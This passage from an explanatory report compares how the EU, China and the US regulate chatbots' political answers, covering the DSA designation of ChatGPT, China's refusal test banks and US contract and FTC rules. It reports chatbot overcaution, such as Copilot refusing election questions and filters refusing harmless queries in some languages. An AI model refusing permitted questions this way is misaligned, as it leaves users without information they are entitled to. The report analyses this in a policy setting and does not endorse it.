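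The DSA's risk duties are separate from its safe harbour, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not settle who is liable for its answers. OpenAI could still argue in court that the designation shows ChatGPT is an intermediary. The Munich judges' reasoning about Google's AI Overview suggests that this argument would do little to shield OpenAI from liability for claims that appear in none of the linked sources.

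### The deadline and the fine

ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines, and designation adds further duties. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), the main ones require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an independent audit every year, give approved researchers access to internal data, and publish an archive of its advertisements. Because OpenAI chooses its own auditor, access for outside researchers is more valuable as a check.

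OpenAI has four months from the Commission's notification to comply. The Commission's announcement gives the deadline as "by January 2027", which fits four months from 31 August. PPC Land gave the end of December, while MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which would be only three months. The extra duties do not apply yet, so nobody can judge how OpenAI will carry them out.

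A company that breaches these obligations under the Digital Services Act (DSA) risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. Fines can be far below the maximum. The Commission's first DSA fine, against X in December 2025, was €120 million.

The risk assessment will be harder for a chatbot than for a conventional search engine. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that AI systems change rapidly through model updates and new functions, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. A yearly report would not have helped with Grok's faulty update of July 2025, which ran for less than a day, but the duty to assess critical new functions before release might have caught it. It is unclear whether changing a few lines in a system prompt would count as a new function, even though such a change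 can alter millions of answers.

### Which of ChatGPT's answers are covered?

Stan gives an example based on reporting by Politico. When somebody asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA's strictest rules should apply to the answer. They may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, although misinformation could easily come up there too.

The same problem arises when a user asks what happened at Auschwitz. The answer may draw on a web search or only on the model's training. The text may be identical either way, and the user may not notice the difference. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess the risk of Holocaust denial in answers based on a search but not in the rest.

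In February 2026, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether a split would leave gaps, according to MLex. The designation did not clearly settle either question because it refers simply to ChatGPT. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that the Commission could apply the DSA to the search features alone or to the whole service.

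Vermeulen and Lemoine, who proposed the search engine category in 2023, offer two ways to extend the rules beyond the search function. The chat function could count as a "related system" of the search function, which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment. Even if it doesn't, the assessment has to cover how the search function selects, ranks and cites sources, and they argue that this requires considering the model's training and design.

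The argument for including conversation seems stronger, because the same model writes both search answers and conversational ones, so a flaw in it will appear in both. But a court might reply that lawmakers wrote the rules for search engines, and that a long private conversation about politics is not a search. The Grok investigation may help settle this. If the Commission rules that Grok is a related system of X, it will have to explain what "related system" means, and that explanation would be hard to limit to one company.

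Many chatbots fall outside this tier. A service with 10 million EU users has no duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess its effect on elections, and neither does the developer of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. National laws on Holocaust denial and incitement still apply to whoever publishes the output.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds fairly little for political answers. Stanusch and colleagues note that it does not deal with content moderation or freedom of expression. No article tells a developer what a chatbot may say about a party, a minority or the Holocaust. Several provisions do affect political output indirectly:

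- Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- The Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, with duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. A campaign's persuasion bot could qualify. A general chatbot usually would not, because influencing votes isn't its intended purpose.
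- Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

The duty on the most capable models matters most here because it applies to the model itself, regardless of how many users a service has. It can therefore cover a model used in many small products, or the part of ChatGPT that converses without searching. But the phrase "society as a whole" is so broad that it gives developers almost no guidance on political answers.

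In December 2026 the EU also began to apply a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures, a response to the Grok images. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are more useful than enforcing the DSA. The same doubt would apply to a special rule on AI and Holocaust denial, since denial is already a crime in France and X must already assess the risk of illegal content.

### Do these duties suppress lawful speech?

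The US government regards much of this as censorship. In September 2026 its Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul the €120 million fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to protect its citizens by law. The fine is a poor example of censorship, though, because it concerned things like misleading blue check marks and an inadequate archive of advertisements, not the removal of opinions.

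Critics have a better argument against Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to reduce harm to civic discourse, because the DSA does not define civic discourse or how much harm is too much. This could lead to collateral censorship if a company decides it is safest for its chatbot to say nothing about immigration during an election campaign. The Commission, which judges whether companies comply, is also a political body. Verfassungsblog supported ChatGPT's designation but raised the concern that no independent agency protects enforcement from political pressure.

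Defenders of the DSA reply that it targets systems, not single statements, and the European Commission's recent cases mostly support this. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects to a feed that draws users into "rabbit holes". In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, the suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training reviewers. Temu was fined for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. None of these cases required a company to remove a lawful political opinion.

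The reply is less convincing for chatbots. A social network can stop promoting a post but leave it up for anyone who looks for it. In a chatbot, the "system" writes the words. If OpenAI changes post-training or adds a filter to protect civic discourse, it changes what ChatGPT tells everyone who asks, including people whose questions carry no risk.

Copilot's handling of election questions shows how this can go wrong. Microsoft's chatbot is part of Bing, which was already designated under the DSA. It began refusing such questions a month after the Commission published its election guidelines. The timing suggests that the guidelines contributed but does not prove it. Google had already limited Gemini's election answers in India, where the DSA does not apply, so companies had other reasons to be cautious.

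Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They found major inconsistencies between languages in what the chatbots blocked. As a result, some voters were refused answers to harmless questions because of the language they used, and others could still get risky answers that the filters were meant to stop.

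Still, the DSA gives a company less reason to refuse questions than a law that penalised each unlawful answer would. A developer that tests its model on the history of Auschwitz, corrects the errors and records both steps has a defence if one bad reply gets through. Refusing every question about the Holocaust would be hard to justify as proportionate and would deprive students of accurate information about a subject on which falsehoods are common. The defenders of the rules have the better case on checkable facts like these.

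The critics' worry remains reasonable for contested opinions, which a developer cannot check against a record. The Commission could reduce this danger by treating excessive refusal as a risk to freedom of information, as Article 34 allows, but it has not done so in any of the cases above.

Researchers will soon be able to look for the effect. Once ChatGPT's new duties apply, approved researchers can ask OpenAI for data to study systemic risks, and others can claim access to data that is publicly available on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses the same powers to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. If ChatGPT starts to refuse lawful political questions in the EU in 2027 but keeps answering them elsewhere, that would be good evidence for the critics.

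## How does China set political limits on a chatbot before release?

China sets scores that a chatbot's answers must meet, whereas the European Union makes large services assess their own risks but sets no such scores. Under a Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of one set of sensitive questions and no more than 5% of another.

### The Interim Measures

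The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve ideals that runs from prosperity to friendship. It also rules out several kinds of content:

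- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- anything that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- incitement to separatism, or content that undermines national unity and social stability
- promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
- false and harmful information

The Measures do not define any of these phrases. An official could decide that an accurate answer about a massacre harms the nation's image, so accuracy alone does not protect a developer the way it largely does under French law on Holocaust denial.

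The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model or use one internally without offering it to the public. They also do not seem to cover a Chinese developer whose chatbot serves only foreign users.

Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, so Chinese regulators can treat the company as the speaker from the start. American and German courts are still working out when a chatbot's maker counts as the speaker.

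According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, an earlier, stricter draft of the rules required a government safety review of every model and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version limited the reviews to services for the public, dropped those fines and called for effective measures from companies instead of perfect results. The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in Chinese AI policy, in which leaders shift the balance between control and growth depending on how they judge the country's technology and economy.

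### Filing and registration

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway or mobilise the public. This almost certainly includes any chatbot that is open to everyone and discusses any topic.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Lawyers call this "dual filing". A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can register the app locally instead.

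The filing process has not kept new products off the market. By the end of 2025, 748 services had filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number.

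### Thirty-one risks

The details of how to assess a model are in a national standard rather than in the Measures. The standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. Some of the companies that must take the test helped to draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

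The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended rather than binding. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected that the standard might become binding in practice. That seems likely, because one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration.

It lists 31 risks in five categories. The table gives the minimum number of keywords and questions a developer should prepare for each risk.

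| Category | Risks | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | None | 20 | None |
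| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine | 2 | None | 20 | None |

The first category closely follows Article 4 of the Measures. It includes terrorism and pornography as well as politics, but the numbers support Bit Wise's view that political control is the standard's main focus.

### Screening the training data

A developer must check each source of training data, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, twice. Before collecting anything, the developer examines a random sample and must exclude the whole source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly refers to the first four categories in the table. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit.

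Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site. If 40 of them contain prohibited material, it can collect the site and filter out the prohibited material. If 60 do, it must drop the whole site, including the other 940 pages. A newspaper that often writes about Chinese dissidents could therefore have its science and sports pages excluded because of its political coverage.

The developer must filter everything that remains. In a final check, people review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

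Developers may use foreign data, which here includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that Chinese companies train on foreign sites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive, even though those sites cover the Tiananmen Square massacre. The developers of ChatGLM, a leading Chinese model, have written that companies sometimes deal with such content by filtering out sensitive keywords and blacklisted pages.

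### The question banks and pass marks

The developer also compiles a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and updates it at least weekly. It then writes three banks of questions, covering every language the chatbot supports, and updates them monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks, in both checks |
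| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

A model has to reach every pass mark. Suppose human reviewers accept 930 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers and the software accepts 945, so it clears 90% in both checks. It also refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 96%. It still fails, because it refuses 21 of the 300 permitted questions, or 7%, and the limit is 15 questions.

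The developer finds that a filter has been blocking every question that contains the word "Xinjiang", and relaxes it. The chatbot now refuses only 12 permitted questions, but it also answers five more forbidden ones. That leaves 283 refusals when it needs 285, so it fails again. To pass, the developer must make the system distinguish a question about Xinjiang's geography from a call for its independence, which a list of words does poorly.

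Chance also affects the result with samples this small. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would score below 95% in more than four out of ten random samples of 300. A model that refuses 97% would do so in about one in fifty. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommends aiming for at least 97%, according to Bit Wise, though its stated reason is that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires.

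### Why a chatbot must answer some questions

Without the third bank, a chatbot could pass by refusing every question, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks and would count as a safe answer even to the general questions. Few people would want to use such a chatbot, and the government wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. Under the standard, a chatbot should therefore refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out prohibited content, and answer all others.

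The must-answer bank probably also has a political purpose, though the standard doesn't give one. It has to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying in its service. The state has its own account of most of these subjects. If a chatbot refused to answer questions about the country's history, users might turn to sources less favourable to the government.

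The standard contains no sample questions or approved answers, and its list of subjects does not mention current leaders. It limits permitted answers only in general terms, stating that they should avoid the 31 risks and fit common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". A question about Uyghur customs presumably belongs in the must-answer bank, and a request for a speech demanding Xinjiang's independence in the must-refuse bank.

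Many questions are harder to classify. A question about how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 is historical and not obviously extreme, so the model should answer it. But an answer that blames Mao Zedong might count as harming the national image. The model can most easily satisfy both requirements by giving the official account, as three Chinese chatbots did when *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested them on the legitimacy of one-party rule. A limit on refusals can therefore lead chatbots to answer more questions without giving users more information.

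### How officials test models

The developer runs all of these tests itself, on questions it wrote. Bit Wise reports that the authorities also get access to a model before release and run their own tests, which may be different and are probably more rigorous. The developer's application includes its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

Press accounts from 2024 describe much larger question sets than the standard does. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. According to the report, companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The CAC may have relaxed its demands since then, or officials may still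 want far more than the published minimum.

By late 2025, companies could hire agencies to coach their models for the test, according to telecomlive.in's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which cites a later Wall Street Journal report. This suggests the test is hard enough for companies to pay for help. Coaching also makes a pass less informative, because a model trained on likely test questions may do worse on the questions real users ask.

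The most recent evidence comes from the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, which in 2026 inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration. According to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, the bureau found that most operators were concentrating on making their models "say fewer wrong things" but lacked verifiable control over what the models produced and how data moved and was used. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety. It said the most common forms of sham compliance were buying security equipment but never using it, and announcing rules but never following them.

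### How strictly does China enforce the standard?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research group that published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release new models. The rules on training data look weakest. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on copyright and on tracing where data came from are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said companies could use prohibited data and hide that they had done so.

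Officials can check a chatbot's answers much more easily than its training data. They can ask it about Tiananmen Square in a few seconds but cannot read the trillions of words it was trained on. They therefore probably enforce the political tests more strictly than the data rules, which fits the police bureau's description of where companies concentrate their efforts.

Even a strict test can miss forbidden answers that a model gives only when tricked. Bit Wise notes that the draft standard's question banks do not require testers to try such tricks, for example by claiming to study foreign misinformation. The final standard separately tells developers to monitor for malicious inputs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that in recent tests, Chinese chatbots could be easier to trick in English than American ones.

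### After release

Once a chatbot is public, its operator must keep monitoring its answers and its users. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. The standard also calls for staff who track changes in national policy, and for a new safety assessment after every important update to the model.

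Companies must also detect prohibited input and suspend service to users who repeatedly enter it. In 2024, according to the report that Language Log quotes, the limit was three improper questions in a row or five in a day. The current standard lets each company set its own limit but requires it to announce the rule. If a company finds someone using the chatbot for illegal activities, it must keep the records and report them.

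The same approach applies to models that run on a phone or laptop. The standard requires the device to have a security module that checks answers against a keyword library, keeps logs, and downloads new keywords when the device goes online. Someone who runs an open-weight model without the developer's app would not have that module.

Members of the public can report a chatbot to the company or the authorities. In April 2026, the CAC opened a special reporting channel as part of a campaign against misuse of AI. By July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to 第一财经's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Their targets included models that had not been filed with regulators, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Some developers strengthened their controls in response, including Zhipu,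 which built a review model to catch conversations whose purpose changes over several messages. The CAC did not give separate figures for political content, so the total does not measure political censorship.

Penalties under the Measures start with warnings, public criticism and orders to fix the problem. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious, and other laws allow fines and criminal charges. The penalties in the cases that the CAC publicised in September 2026 were fairly mild. According to 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), regulators warned a company in Jiangsu and ordered it to correct its conduct after two of its websites offered access to several models without a security assessment. In Sichuan, regulators took an AI mini-program offline because it had no labels or assessment.

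Other recent actions also concerned subjects besides politics. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) describes penalties against the video editor CapCut and two other apps. In September, regulators told the operators of Doubao, Qwen and other leading chatbots to check how well they block content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

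The absence of political answers from these cases is weak evidence that officials tolerate them. Companies remove most such answers before release, and officials have little reason to publicise the ones that get through. None of the cases involved punishment for refusing too much, either. The 5% limit gives developers a reason to make their chatbots answer harmless questions during testing, but once a service is running, its operator probably worries far more about a forbidden answer than about an unnecessary refusal.

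### Foreign chatbots

Most people in mainland China cannot easily use a Western chatbot. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) describes such services as blocked, and Woo reports that the major American models are mostly unavailable. Article 20 of the Measures lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. Like Turkey's blocks on Grok's posts, such measures do not require a defendant.

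There is still demand for these products. One Shanghai company charged WeChat users for a service that posed as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT, according to sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. The market regulator then fined it 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) for unfair competition, not for prohibited speech.

It is less clear whether a Chinese company can build a chatbot on a foreign model. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers that relied on another company's foundation model had to choose one that had completed filing. Some readers took this as a ban on models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it retrained the model enough. Bit Wise notes that the later draft of the standard removed the clause. The final version does not restore it, but only apps that use a filed model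 can take the simpler registration route.

Foreign companies can file too. Apple completed filing for its generative AI service, Apple Intelligence, on tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A foreign developer that wanted to offer a general chatbot this way would have to accept the political tests.

### The government's reasons, and what other countries share

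The Measures' stated aims are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security. Woo reports that Xi Jinping has said AI brings "unprecedented risks" and that China's national emergency plan now lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics. People familiar with the government's thinking told him that officials are also wary of regulating so much that China falls behind the United States.

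These rules protect users as well as the Party. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots are safer by some measures, as they produce less violent and pornographic content and are less likely to steer users towards self-harm. Sheehan says political content is the Party's first priority, but that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other effects, especially on children.

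European and American laws also cover many of the 31 risks on the list, including privacy violations, copyright infringement, defamation, discrimination and fraud. Even in the first category, the rules on terrorism and ethnic hatred overlap with European ones, such as France's law against incitement to racial hatred.

The rules against questioning the socialist system, harming the national image or undermining "social stability" are much harder to defend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has not ratified, does not list protecting a country's image as a ground for limiting speech, and terms this vague would probably also fail its legality requirement.

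Some of the shared rules can also serve political control. A ban on "false and harmful information" can stop a chatbot from inventing a bank collapse, but also from repeating a true accusation of corruption that officials have declared false.

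## How does the US government press chatbot makers without a ban on political speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution would almost certainly prohibit anything like China's banks of questions that chatbots must refuse. American officials who object to chatbots' political answers have instead used powers meant for other purposes: buying software, investigating companies and policing advertising. All three powers have proper uses, so it is hard to tell when officials are using them to change lawful answers.

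### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government, not companies, so it does not stop a developer from building a chatbot that favours one party. Whether the government may punish the developer depends partly on whether the chatbot's answers count as speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had limited how social networks could remove or demote users' posts, largely because state politicians thought the networks were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that networks exercise editorial judgment when they select and arrange posts, much as newspapers do, and that the government may not "un-bias" the result to get a balance it prefers.

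In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in detail that chatbots should get the same protection. They point out that post-training requires people to judge which answers are better, so a developer has no neutral version of a chatbot to restore. They add that users have their own right to receive information, whatever its source.

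The main counter-argument is that nobody at the company chooses the chatbot's words. The social networks in *Moody* applied rules that people had written about which posts to favour, but a model generates sentences its developer has never seen. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised a version of this problem when she asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

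A federal judge in Florida had similar doubts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had finally decided whether the output was speech.

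A developer defending an answer about Donald Trump would probably be in a stronger position than Character.AI was, because political speech gets the most protection and Garcia's complaint was about a dangerous product, not an opinion. Still, the Supreme Court has not decided whether generated text is the developer's speech. If a developer won that point, it could have more difficulty using Section 230 as a defense, because the answer would be its own speech.

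### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may criticise a chatbot as harshly as they like and try to persuade its maker, but they may not threaten the company with government power in order to punish or suppress speech. This limit comes mainly from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

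Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. Coercion doesn't require a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors notices about books it considered objectionable, even though the commission had no power to ban them. An American version of India's March 2024 advisory would probably violate the same rule.

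It is less clear who would enforce the First Amendment against this kind of pressure. A company that depends on regulators' goodwill may prefer to change its chatbot quietly rather than sue. Its users could sue instead, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of posts could not, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Chatbot users would find this even harder to show, since they rarely know why a model answered as it did.

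Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would somewhat limit government pressure on chatbot makers. It would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF.

### Conditions on federal contracts

The government has the most freedom when it is the customer. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, quotes both in his instructions to agencies:

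- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

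By themselves, these principles could suit an administration of either party. But the order also lists ideas the government objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, all of which Americans associate with the left. A vendor that wanted to keep its contracts would know to check its chatbot's answers on these subjects first.

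The duties on vendors are mostly about paperwork. For every language model it buys, an agency must request the developer's policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

- training that affects how factual the answers are
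- system prompts, especially on handling disputed or incomplete information
- the types of output that filters restrict
- the vendor's own tests for bias, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government.

The final item covers American states as well as foreign countries. A developer that had adjusted its model for Colorado, the European Union or China might have to disclose the change to a federal customer, even if it never affected the answers that customer received.

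Unlike China's standard, Vought's guidance sets no pass mark, and it advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. But agencies must write the requirements into contracts and reserve the right to terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules do not bind national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

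Lawfare, a legal publication, fairly complains that vendors can evaluate themselves, which means a vendor might satisfy an agency with documents without changing any of its chatbot's answers. Its complaint that existing contracts get a "free pass" is a little too strong, because Vought tells agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

Agencies have begun to put the guidance into practice. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying it. In June, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the clause exempts models embedded in common commercial products.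 An earlier draft had banned AI components from foreign-controlled companies, but the new one asks contractors to maximise their use of models that meet certain criteria, including who controls the developer (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The proposed clause, quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), bans intentionally embedding ideological judgments. It is stricter than the executive order because it lacks the order's exception for judgments that users request or can readily discover. If the GSA keeps that wording, a developer could no longer comply simply by being open about its choices.

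Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which criticise the order, say its conditions may well be lawful for models the government itself buys. But the Supreme Court has held that the government may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme it is funding. A vendor can often satisfy a federal customer by giving it a separate system prompt, without changing what the public gets. If the vendor instead retrains its only model to keep the contract, everyone else gets the new answers too.

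The threat of losing federal business is real. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and called it a "radical left, woke company". The three groups contrast this with xAI, which won a defence contract worth up to $200 million shortly after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The dispute with Anthropic was largely about limits on military use, so it is weak evidence that the government punishes political answers. But other vendors could reasonably conclude that a reputation for left-wing politics is bad for business.

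### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which somebody had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three of the chatbots had ranked Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting such answers as factual, and demanded internal records about how their chatbots produced them. He also suggested that the companies could lose their federal safe harbour under Section 230 if their chatbots were biased, although that law does not require neutrality.

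The evidence was thin. The test used a single opinion question with no correct answer. Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents, so Bailey was demanding that Microsoft explain a ranking Copilot had not produced.

His letters look much like coercion under *Vullo*. He had the power to sue, he mentioned legal consequences, and he was objecting to an opinion about a politician he supported. His best defence would be that attorneys general routinely request documents before deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

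Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September. Neither he nor his successor appears to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or any findings, and there is no public sign that the companies changed their chatbots because of the letters. The letters could still have had an effect, since the easiest response to such a demand is to make a chatbot decline to rank presidents.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

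A year later, the federal government proposed a more careful version of Bailey's argument. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, mainly targets state AI laws. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC finally published its draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 1 July 2026.

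The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies break it if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
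2. Consumers therefore expect truthful and accurate answers. They have no reason to suspect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives", in a passage that Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) reproduces.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards such an objective defeats that expectation.
4. The company has therefore probably deceived its customers, whatever its motive, unless it told them clearly.

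The FTC's main example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could also break the law. The FTC's theory doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), it also doesn't cover blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

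The invented cases below show how the theory would apply to political answers.

| What the company does | Deceptive, on the FTC's theory? | What the FTC would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises that it gives its chatbot no political instructions, but tells it to favour one party | Yes | Whether the advertisement matches the instructions |
| Promises only "helpful" answers, and secretly trains the chatbot to play down one party's failures | Probably | Whether "helpful" implies neutral, and which answers are distorted |
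| Does the same, with a prominent notice on every screen | No | Whether the notice is clear enough |
| Releases a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a senator by mistake | No, unless the company misrepresented how often this happens | Whether the error was really accidental |

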